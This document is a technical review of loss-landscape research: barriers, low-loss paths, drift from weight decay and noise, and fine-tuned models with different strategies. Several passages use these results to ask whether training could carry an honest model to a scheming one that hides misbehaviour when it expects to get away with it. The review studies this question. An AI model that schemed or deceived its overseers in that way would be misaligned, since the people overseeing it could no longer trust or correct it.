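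Suppose that for some image the trained weights favour the correct class by 10 and the biases favour a wrong class by 1, so the trained network classifies the image correctly. At a fraction α of the way along the line, a network with r layers classifies it correctly only if 10α^r exceeds α. This happens after α = 0.32 with three layers and after α = 0.77 with ten. Before that point, the network misclassifies the image even though its weights already favour the correct class.

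In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues show that the classes' biases drift apart, even when every class has the same number of examples, because the network learns some classes before others. Once the network has learned a class, training lowers that class's bias so that the network doesn't assign the class to images of classes it hasn't learned yet. The class it learns last ends up with the largest bias. Small experiments with two and three digits from MNIST showed this order, but in other experiments the biases sometimes departed from it.

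Removing the biases greatly shortened or eliminated the plateau in the error rate but barely changed the plateau in the loss. Deeper networks and smaller initial weights lengthened both plateaus. Training succeeded in every setting, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the plateau reveals much about how hard the networks were to train.

### Whether the shape tracks difficulty

Vlaar and Frankle changed one part of the training setup at a time to test what one could learn from the loss curve. They mainly used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured success by test accuracy.

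Some results fit the view that successful training tends to coincide with a steady fall in loss along the line. Initializing from a network pretrained on ImageNet made the loss fall steadily and raised accuracy. Initializing from a network trained on random labels made the loss barrier along the line higher and, without weight decay, lowered accuracy.

Other results went the opposite way:

- With a moderate weight decay of 0.0001, the loss fell steadily in every run. At 0.0005 it had a long plateau, but accuracy was at its highest.
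- The fixed learning rate of 0.01, the only one of the three without a steady fall, gave the best accuracy.
- Training on fewer images made the loss fall steadily but gave a worse network.
- Some blocks of layers had barriers when Vlaar and Frankle moved only that block along the line. Lowering the learning rate for those blocks removed the barriers and substantially reduced accuracy.

This is good evidence that the curve does not predict how well the trained network will perform. It is weaker evidence about the difficulty of training, since test accuracy also depends on generalization. Training on fewer images is presumably easier, and the line did become smoother in that case. In the experiments by Lucas and colleagues, some runs trained successfully despite large rises in loss along the line, which is a more direct reason to separate the line's shape from the difficulty of training.

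Vlaar and Frankle also trained networks starting from the top of a barrier on the line. These networks began with a higher loss than randomly initialized ones, but they trained faster and reached higher test accuracy. The line from the new start to the new solution had no barrier. Starting from other points far enough along the original line often worked about as well, probably because the weights there already contained part of the trained solution. The loss at a point is therefore a poor guide to how easily a network can train from it.

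The loss can fall steadily along the straight line from initialization to solution even when training is very slow. Suppose every weight in the chain starts at 0.1 and gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1. With two weights, both exceed 0.9 after 16 steps. With ten, the initial gradient for each weight is about two billionths, and reaching 0.9 takes more than 60 million steps. In both cases, the loss falls along the entire line.

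Wang and colleagues construct two functions that make the separation complete. One is

f(x, z) = −T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴

where T(x, x, x) is a cubic expression in the entries of the list x. Finding the lowest point is NP-hard in general, because it requires finding the direction of x that makes the cubic expression largest. Yet from a start with x = 0 and a large enough z, the loss on the straight line to the lowest point is convex and falls throughout. Drawing the line requires the answer to the hard part of the problem, so the smooth descent doesn't make the answer any easier to find.

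Like the ring function, the other function has a circular valley around a hill, but its valley floor slopes down to a lowest point at (0, −1). Gradient descent easily reaches this point from almost anywhere by following the valley. But the straight line to it from a start near (0, 1) crosses the hill, which forms a large barrier. Along this line, the loss rises from about −0.67 to nearly 0 before falling to −1.33.

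### Physics problems and language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, instead trained networks to solve a differential equation. This training requires no labelled examples because the loss measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation or, in a second version, the energy of the physical system the equation describes.

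Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used both losses, three sizes of initial weights and ten repeats of each combination. The loss fell steadily along all 60 lines. This extends the finding to a new kind of loss, but the conditions were favourable because the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units and the learning rate for Adam was 0.001. Lucas and colleagues had also found no rises in loss at that learning rate for 24 classifiers without batch normalization. Straight lines between two solutions of the same physics problem still had high barriers.

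Lucas and colleagues tested language models by training two copies of RoBERTa on Esperanto text from different random starts. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from either start to either solution. More recent tests use the line from a pretrained base model to a version trained further, for instance to follow instructions.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports no barrier on this line for two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the loss rises steadily towards the further-trained model, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also found no sharp barriers and a rise in loss towards the further-trained end. Both measured how well the models predict text. *Thinking at the Right Size* attributes the rise to its test text, a large general collection that suits base models better.

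Whether the loss falls along the line depends on which loss one measures. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) describes how, in fine-tuning generally, accuracy on the new task rises steadily along the line from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one, while accuracy on the original task falls.

After heavier further training, the loss along the line can rise much more. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports rises of 6.7 to 7.8 on the line between the base Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions whose pretraining continued on code or mathematics. A rise of 7 cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token to about a thousandth of its previous value, on a geometric average. These versions began from the same pretrained weights as the instruction-following version, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee low loss along the line.

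### One starting point, many solutions

Even if the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, this would give little support to the claim that training can move a model between strategies. Researchers can draw the line only after training has found the solution at its far end. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that SGD does not follow the line. For one of their digit classifiers, a low but steep obstacle kept SGD in a narrow canyon, away from the smooth slope along the line.

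Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points unrelated to its training. For both an MNIST classifier and a ResNet-20, the loss along these lines behaved much as it did on the line from the network's own starting point. The steady fall therefore seems to reflect where random networks in general lie relative to a solution, rather than the starting point or route of a particular training run.

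Loss can fall steadily along the straight lines from one starting point to two solutions even when there is a barrier between the solutions. Lucas and colleagues found this with ten Fashion-MNIST classifiers. They saw no barriers on the lines from any of the starting points to any of the solutions, but they did see barriers between the solutions. Two of these solutions could be connected by following one line back to a starting point and another line to the second solution. The highest loss on this path would be that of an untrained network, so the network would lose everything it had learned before reaching the second solution. A model that already performs well and might turn into a schemer starts at a low-loss solution rather than at initialization.

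Frankle's experiments with later starting points are closer to that situation. He saved each network at many stages of training and drew a line from each saved copy to the final parameters of the same run. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier appeared on lines that started after about 16 of 62,560 steps. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it appeared on lines that started after about 256 of 112,590 steps. The barriers disappeared on lines that started after about 2,000 steps for ResNet-20, 8,000 for VGG-16 and 50,000 for ResNet-50.

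Frankle suggests that the line from the random start may avoid a barrier only because an untrained network's loss is so high that it has little room to rise. A partly trained network has a lower loss, which leaves more room for a rise. The barriers on his lines that start later in training are evidence against the idea that the straight line from a partly trained network to a better one is usually free of barriers. They don't show that barriers block training, because SGD reached the far end of the line by another route in every one of these runs.

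## Whether training follows a low-loss path that exists

Training can follow a low-loss path from one solution to another only if the loss falls all the way along it or something else pushes the network along it. SGD must also take that path rather than another. Curve-finding methods show only that a low-loss path exists, because they start from both trained networks, whereas SGD has only the gradient at its current point.

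### Three versions of the ring valley

Small changes to the ring function (x² + y² − 1)² show how much these claims differ. Let φ be the angle around the circle, so that the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie at φ = 0 and φ = π. Adding a small term that depends only on φ raises parts of the valley floor without changing how steep the valley's sides are.

| Version | Height of the valley floor | Loss at φ = 0, π/2 and π | Plain gradient descent from just off φ = 0 |
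|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Stays where it is |
| Humped | ε sin² φ | 0, ε, 0 | Slides back to φ = 0 |
| Tilted | ε(1 + cos φ)/2 | ε, ε/2, 0 | Travels to φ = π |

If barriers of up to ε are ignored, the two ends are connected in all three versions, but gradient descent gets from one to the other only in the tilted version. Each step changes φ by −η times the slope of the floor, which is 0 in the flat version, ε sin 2φ in the humped version and −(ε/2) sin φ in the tilted version. The start has to be slightly off φ = 0 because the slope there is zero in all three.

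Gradient descent moves slowly along the valley even in the tilted version. With ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 21,000 steps to get from φ = 0.01 to φ = π − 0.01, whereas a small displacement across the valley shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. The valley also slopes down only toward φ = π, so gradient descent that starts near φ = π never gets back to φ = 0.

### Copying a network partway through training

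Frankle and colleagues measured how early in training a network's final basin is determined. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and finished training each copy with a different order of examples and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the barrier in error rate on the straight line between the finished copies, again ignoring any rise below 2%.

Copies of a network made before any training had a high barrier between them after training, except in the case of a small digit classifier. The worst networks on the line between the trained copies did no better than random guessing. The barrier was lower when the copies were made later in training, and it vanished when they were made late enough.

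| Network and data | Point of copying at which the barrier vanishes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, the barrier for ResNet-50 vanished later, and for Inception-v3 it never did within the range they tested. Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the trend by itself. To rule this out, they repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, gave every pair of copies a full-length training run, and got the same results.

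Frankle and colleagues expected, based on the 2018 experiments, that curved low-loss paths join all these networks, including the copies that ended up in different basins. If SGD moved easily along such paths towards the solution it favours most, two copies of one network trained on the same data should end up in the same basin however early they separated. But the random order of examples near the start of training can determine which basin a run ends in, and the rest of training doesn't undo this, which suggests that training is path-dependent even where curved low-loss paths exist.

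A barrier on the line between two trained networks does not prove that anything blocks other paths between them. Two runs that stopped on opposite sides of the flat ring would also have such a barrier. The two basins could also contain networks that behave alike and differ only in the order of their units.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested that last possibility by giving both copies the same data order and making one small change to the weights of one copy. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier at the end. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

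Reordering the units with weight matching did not lower these barriers, and copies with higher barriers between them had less similar internal activations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably compute different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would lower the barriers.

How early a run commits also depends on the training settings. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights with different data orders. Networks with one hidden layer, trained with Adam at a high learning rate, had a barrier in training error of 2.9 percentage points. The barrier fell to 0.2 points when the learning rate was raised gradually over the first 5% of training (warm-up). Since warm-up changes only the start of training, they take this as a sign that the runs separate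 early. The choice of optimizer mattered even more. At moderate learning rates, eight-layer networks with no activation functions had a barrier close to zero with SGD and 74 points with Adam.

A model that might become a schemer would usually be heavily pretrained. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining didn't always help. When they fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers between its copies on two of the five tasks. Longer pretraining also sometimes made the language model OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. So a small disturbance early in fine-tuning can still send a heavily pretrained language model to a different basin. This is evidence against the simple view that pretraining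 already determines which basin a model will end up in, but it leaves open whether the basins differ in anything like honesty.

### Ridges that form on the way down

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, copied a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and tracked the error along the line between the two copies throughout training, not only at the end. Copies made at epoch 0 had a wide ridge of high error between them from early on. Copies made at epoch 1 or 2 descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a ridge appeared between them, lower than the one for epoch 0, and lasted until the end of training. Copies made at epoch 15 had only a small bump between them.

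They compare training to two hikers coming down a foggy mountain, each following the slope underfoot. Hikers who separate near the summit may come down on different sides of the mountain, while hikers who separate lower down are probably on the same side, with at most a small ridge between them. On this "mountainside and ridge" account, a barrier between two trained networks is what remains of a ridge that began to separate them much earlier. Other measurements fit this account. Copies made earlier in training ended up at wider angles to each other, and the direction in which they differed settled sooner.

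Singh and colleagues also estimate the height of the barrier. If d is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the loss curves in a similar way at both ends, with second derivatives H, then the barrier at the midpoint is roughly

⅛ dᵀHd

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the estimated barrier. The estimates were in the right range for the networks studied, but they can be very inaccurate when the endpoints are far apart. On the line across the ring, d has length 2 and the curvature is 8, so the formula gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1.

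The account explains why runs that separate early have high barriers on the straight line between them. It leaves open whether a curved low-loss path connects them, and the curved paths found between trained networks suggest that one often does. But nothing drives a run that only reduces the loss to follow such a path after it reaches a minimum.

### Training with restarts

Some training methods seem better suited to moving between solutions. SGD with warm restarts repeatedly lowers the learning rate smoothly to almost zero, then raises it sharply. One explanation for its good results was that each cycle settles in a local minimum and the next restart moves the network out of it.

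In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They saved the network at epochs 30, 70 and 150, each just before a restart. On the lines from epochs 30 and 70 to epoch 150, the training loss rose far above its value at either end. With an ordinary schedule and no restarts, the lines between networks saved at different epochs showed no barrier, and the loss fell almost steadily along them.

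Gotmare and colleagues write that training with restarts "moves over barriers". By their definition, a run does this if some point on the straight line between two saved networks has a higher loss than both. A run that went round the flat ring from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) would qualify, even though its loss never rose. The result shows that restarts take the network to places the ordinary schedule doesn't reach, but not that the network passed through a region of higher loss on the way.

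They also did not confirm that training visits several minima. Neither the network at epoch 70 nor the one at epoch 150 was strictly a local minimum, and a plot of the loss around them didn't show two separate basins. The curve they found between these networks passed through points with lower training loss than the network at epoch 150, though those points generalized worse. The run therefore ended without following an existing path to lower training loss.

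### Drift caused by weight decay

The best reply to this is that in real training, unlike in plain gradient descent on the loss, weight decay and gradient noise can both push a network along a completely flat valley floor.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a very simple example. A model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, so its loss is

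(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss. From (−1, 1), the gradient pushes both weights up equally, and within about ten steps the model is near (0, 2). The gradient can't change the difference between the weights, but weight decay shrinks it a little at every step, so over a few hundred steps the model drifts along the line to about (1, 1), the solution closest to the origin.

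The drift also replaces a wrong rule with the right one while the training loss hardly changes. At (0, 2) the model doubles the second number, which is right for 1 + 1 but gives 2 for 3 + 1. At (1, 1) it adds the two numbers.

Musat proves that something similar happens in much larger networks. Near the set of zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the loss points almost straight at the set, so it holds the network there without moving it along the set. Weight decay then moves the network along the set in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a closely related result and show that with weight decay of strength λ, this drift becomes noticeable after a time of about 1/λ, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait.

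In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from about half its entries. The true table was simple because every row was a mixture of the same three rows. The training loss fell to almost zero by about time 1, but the model still got the hidden entries wrong. The loss then stayed near zero while the model drifted to the true table, which it reached by about time 10,000. A network with 100 ReLU units, fitted to ten points on a curve, similarly moved from an irregular function to a much simpler one.

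Musat also simulated the drift for addition modulo 37, which works like addition on a clock with 37 hours, keeping the training loss at exactly zero from the start. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. This gives a mechanism for the grokking that Hubinger cites as evidence of low path dependence. A network can fit its data in one way and later drift to a solution that generalizes better without meeting a barrier.

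This is the strongest evidence so far for the no-barrier argument, because the network actually moves along the valley, and its behaviour on new inputs changes as it does. But the proofs assume very small learning rates and very weak weight decay. Boursier and colleagues leave out classification, where the loss can keep falling as the weights grow without limit, so there is no valley floor to drift along. Musat doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The experiments also use small models, and the drift takes far longer than the initial fit.

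Weight decay moves a network only towards smaller weights. It does not move the network along the flat ring, because every point on the ring is equally far from the origin.

### Drift caused by gradient noise

Noise can move a network along a valley too. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies the one-unit network with weights v and w, but adds random noise to the labels. The average loss becomes (vw − 1)² + 1, and no choice of weights can remove the extra 1. Gradient descent on this average loss would stop when it reached the curve vw = 1, but SGD reaches the curve quickly and then drifts slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

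It stops there because those points have the least gradient noise. On the curve, the gradients from single examples average to zero, but their mean square is 4(v² + w²), which is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1). Without label noise, every example's gradient would be zero everywhere on the curve, and the drift would stop. The drift doesn't change the network's behaviour, since every point on the curve gives the same function.

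*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives an example even closer to the ring, an elliptical valley centred on the origin. After reaching the valley, SGD with noisy labels moves towards its flatter parts at the ends of the long axis, where the loss rises less steeply on either side. Weight decay would pull towards the ends of the short axis, which are closest to the origin. So even in two dimensions, the direction of the drift depends on the balance between noise and weight decay.

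Drift and early commitment can occur in the same run. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed SGD repeatedly escape sharp valleys and move to flatter regions before it became confined to one basin. Stronger noise delayed the confinement, which made a flat final solution more likely.

### Paths that narrow in the middle

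If noise pushes a network towards the wider parts of a valley, the width of the known low-loss paths affects whether training follows them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that these paths narrow between their ends.

They explain the effect with a straight valley. Let y be the position along it and x the displacement to the side, with loss

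½ g(y) x²

The floor at x = 0 is flat, and a larger g(y) means a narrower valley. Noise of strength T keeps knocking the network sideways, so that x² averages T/g(y). The loss then pushes the network along the valley with an average force of

−½ T g′(y)/g(y)

which points towards smaller g, where the valley is wider. (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the direction.) Without noise there is no push.

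If the valley curves four times as steeply in the middle as at the ends in one sideways direction, the network will in the long run spend half as much time on a stretch in the middle as on an equally long stretch near an end. If the same holds for 100 independent directions, it will spend less time in the middle by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Real noise is less regular, but the calculation shows how a path with no barrier in the loss can become practically impassable. Di Carlo and colleagues call such a narrowing an *entropic barrier*.

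To test this, they trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and joined them by paths, using the chain method of Draxler and colleagues. The training loss in the middle of the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks at various points along one path, ran SGD for 15 steps, moved each network back to the nearest point on the path, and repeated this many times.

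The networks returned to the nearer end of the path, even though the training loss was higher there. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make the noise stronger. In this experiment, SGD moved toward the end of the path even though the loss fell in the other direction.

The evidence has some weaknesses. When Di Carlo and colleagues let SGD run freely, it left the path, so their experiment measures the push along the path, not where a normal run would go. They also tested movement on only one path. The chain method searches for low loss rather than width, so a wider path between the same networks might exist. They acknowledge that the search may bias the result, but they also found a rise in curvature on straight lines between copied networks, where no search had chosen the path. As they made the copies later in training, the loss barrier faded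 sooner than the rise in curvature.

Drift therefore answers the objection that a flat path gives training no direction. Weight decay pushes a model towards smaller weights, and noise pushes it towards wider valleys. These pushes would carry an honest model towards a schemer only if a connected valley joined the two and the schemer had smaller weights or lay in a wider part of the valley. Hubinger's claim that schemers are simpler might suggest that they would have smaller weights, but none of these experiments tests this. Where the gradient of the reward nearly vanishes, as it can in reinforcement learning, even weak pushes could determine which way a model moves.

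## Whether networks that solve a task in different ways are connected

The argument that barriers rarely stop training depends on there being low-loss paths between networks that solve a task in different ways. Most connectivity experiments can't show that such paths exist, because they join networks trained in the same way on the same data, which tend to learn the same easy features. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this shared tendency may help explain why the paths between them are so simple.

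Suppose that in a set of photographs every cow stands on grass. A classifier can find the cows by recognizing either the animal or the grass. If SGD nearly always learns the grass, almost any pair of trained networks will be two grass detectors, and low-loss paths between them would not tell us whether such a path connects a grass detector to a cow detector. Testing that requires two networks with the same loss but different strategies, and inputs on which those strategies give different answers.

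### Two clues that always agree

A model with two weights shows what such a test could find. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on an object's shape, and c be +1 or −1 depending on its background. In the training data the two always agree, and the correct output is the value they share. The model outputs a·s + b·c, so its squared error is

(a + b − 1)²

The setting (1, 0) uses only the shape and (0, 1) uses only the background. Both have zero loss, and so does every point on the straight line between them. In test images with a misleading background, c = −s, but the correct output is still s.

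| Weights (a, b) | Training loss | Output when the background misleads |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | s (correct) |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 0.5s (right sign) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | −0.5s (wrong sign) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −s (wrong) |

The model's strategy changes completely along the line while the training loss stays at zero. The gradient is zero everywhere on the line, so gradient descent doesn't move the model along it. Weight decay would move the model to the middle, where both clues count equally, just as it moved Musat's two-weight model to the point closest to the origin.

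Gradient descent favours one strategy only if the two have different losses on the training data. If the background indicates the wrong label in 1% of the training images, the loss at (1 − t, t) becomes 0.04t². Gradient descent then moves the model all the way to the shape solution, about a hundred times more slowly than it first descended into the valley.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers with different weaknesses

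Real networks sometimes arrive at different strategies by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

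All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and two networks agreed on the label for 93.1% of the pairs on average. They differed far more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy on all the pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

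McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface has many local minima that attract the models equally, but they didn't measure the surface. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured it using the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. For each pair of models, they computed the loss on 512 held-out MNLI examples at eleven evenly spaced points along the straight line between them.

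The usual barrier can miss a rise in the middle of the line, because moving a fine-tuned model slightly towards another often lowers its loss. Suppose the loss at five points along the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. No point has a higher loss than the ends, so the barrier is zero, yet the loss rises by 0.2 between the second point and the fourth. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, or 0.2 in this example.

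They then used an algorithm that groups together models with small gaps between them. It split the MNLI models into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. They did the same for 100 models trained to recognize duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 trained to recognize grammatical sentences (CoLA). The diagnostic set for QQP, PAWS, contains questions with their words rearranged. The one for CoLA contains sentences from linguistics papers that the training set doesn't use.

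Juneja and colleagues give the barrier heights only in plots, which show low barriers within a cluster and much higher ones between clusters. The table gives each cluster's average score on the ordinary and diagnostic tests, measured as accuracy for MNLI and HANS, F1 for QQP and PAWS, and a correlation coefficient for CoLA. The last column is the difference divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

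| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| HANS, word overlap | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 (one model) | 0.1 |
| CoLA, new papers | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) | −2.6 |

On MNLI, Juneja and colleagues describe models in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster use syntax but have their own shortcut of accepting any complete phrase from the first sentence as entailed. A model with this shortcut infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on such pairs. The two clusters therefore make different mistakes, which counts against the idea that one simply contains worse models.

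But these labels fit only loosely. An accuracy of 30% is worse than guessing, so even the models in the larger cluster usually accept a false conclusion when the words overlap. A pure bag-of-words model would also accept "The artist slept", because all three words appear in the first sentence. The clusters seem to differ in how much their models rely on each shortcut.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the split by HANS score essentially equivalent to the split by connectivity, which slightly overstates the match. The best of the 12 models scored 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS. If the larger cluster's scores were normally distributed, about a tenth of that cluster's models would have scored lower than this.

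The other two tasks give weaker evidence. On QQP, the ordinary score separates the clusters much better than the PAWS score does, and the clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept that the PAWS shortcut may not be what distinguishes these clusters. On CoLA, a single model lay apart from the other 47, with the same ordinary score but a better score on sentences from new papers. This is consistent with barriers separating models that use different strategies, but with only one such model, the result could also be chance.

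Differences in the order of hidden units don't seem to explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Git Re-Basin within each attention head, and the methods found no better order. The researchers also ruled out sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around a model), because it predicted HANS accuracy poorly. The distance between two models' weights revealed the clusters almost as well as the convexity gap did, so distance may matter more than the barriers.

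### Clusters that keep their members

Juneja and colleagues measured the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training to reach the larger one. Some models near the boundary between the clusters did move towards the larger cluster, but those near the middle of the smaller cluster moved further into it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a training run.

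The word "trap" suggests a barrier in every direction, but the paper's own experiment with MNLI models counts against that. The curve-finding method of Garipov and colleagues easily found curved paths between models in the two clusters, with nearly constant MNLI loss. So, at least on MNLI, a model in the smaller cluster can leave it along a low-loss path. The loss on HANS rose to a peak along these paths, so some models along the way generalize badly even though their MNLI loss is low.

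The clusters also depend on how the models were trained. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, generalized better on HANS and showed no clear clusters, though the barriers between its copies were about as high. With BERT, training only the final layer before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the convexity gaps and left only a slight outlier. These results make it doubtful that every language model would show a split like the one on MNLI.

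*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger language models can undergo bigger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse, and calls the region of stable performance a basin. It describes the region around one model at a time, so it can't show whether two models with different strategies would lie in the same basin.

### Images with planted cues

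Researchers have to infer a text model's strategy from its mistakes. Lubana and colleagues avoided this by adding artificial cues to images. In CIFAR-10, they added a small box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, each photograph was joined to a picture of clothing that indicated its class. These cues are much easier to learn than the photographs, so networks trained on the altered images rely on the cues.

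To compare strategies, Lubana and colleagues use *interventions*, each of which changes one attribute of an input and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an attribute if its loss is the same when that attribute takes random values:

L(D) = average over values v of L(D with the attribute set to v)

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions. A network that uses only the box and one that uses only the photograph are not mechanistically similar, because changing the box affects only the first. Lubana and colleagues prove that testing one attribute at a time is enough, because a network invariant to each of two changes separately is also invariant to both together.

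Whether two networks count as mechanistically similar depends on which interventions the comparison includes. An honest model and a schemer could count as similar unless one of the interventions changed whether the schemer expected to get away with misbehaving. Two networks that always give the same answers would count as similar whichever interventions were included, even if they used different algorithms.

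Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with and without boxes, then tried to connect a network that used the boxes to one that ignored them. The straight line between the two had a barrier, and matching their units by activations didn't remove it. But a quadratic curve like those of Garipov and colleagues connected them, and accuracy on boxed images stayed high along the curve.

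Moving the box to a random position greatly reduces the accuracy of the network at one end of the curve but has no effect on the network at the other end. The network must stop relying on the box somewhere in between, yet accuracy on ordinary boxed images does not reveal this change. A curve found using one version of the images, with low loss on that version, did not generally have low loss on the others.

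This is direct evidence that a low-loss path can join two strategies, though only for small image classifiers with very simple cues. Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that such a path exists in any network with enough spare units. A commenter on *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, an online post by Samin, finds a gap in the proof, though the curves don't depend on it. The proof relies on two theorems. One assumes that the smallest network able to fit the data has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its units, which rules out different strategies. The other, Nguyen's 2019 theorem, would close the gap but only for networks far wider than ordinary ones.

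### What a barrier on the straight line indicates

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on dissimilar mechanisms if a barrier remains on the linear path between them after matching. If this is true, such a barrier could be used to test whether networks solve a task differently. The conjecture is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-20s of ordinary width that kept large barriers after matching, unless those networks also rely on different features or the matching missed a better ordering.

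In the opposite direction, they prove that if two networks with one hidden layer fit the data perfectly using features of different complexity, no reordering of their hidden units can remove the barrier between them. For the loss to stay zero along the straight line between the networks, matched ReLU units must switch on for the same inputs. A complicated feature requires units that switch on in a different pattern from those for a simple one, so the units can't match.

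Different strategies don't always produce a barrier. The straight line between the shape and background solutions in the two-weight model has none, and Lubana and colleagues note that the same holds for any linear system. They expect strategies of similar complexity to be the most likely to connect by a straight line without a barrier. A low barrier therefore doesn't prove that two networks work alike. It is unclear whether honesty and scheming would be similar enough in complexity for this exception to apply, and the experiments provide no evidence either way.

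### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in use

Lubana and colleagues next asked whether ordinary fine-tuning can change a network's strategy. In one experiment, they trained networks on images with boxes and then for another 100 epochs on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks generally stayed linearly connected to their earlier versions and kept using the box when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on the line between the two versions, and the networks became invariant to the box.

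When the box had predicted the class perfectly in the first stage, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a new strategy. Those networks had learned almost nothing about the photographs, so they had to learn another way to classify them.

In a second experiment, they compared several methods of fine-tuning networks on only 2,500 images without cues. Their own method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, adds two terms to the usual loss. The first pushes the loss on cued images towards 1 at a random point on the line between the current network and the original one, which creates a barrier between them. The second reduces the difference between the network's average internal responses to images of each class with and without the cue.

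The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, when 60% of the original training images had a cue. In the last column, the cue indicates one class and the photograph shows a random one, so high accuracy there means the network follows the cue.

| Data and method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
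| CIFAR-10, ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
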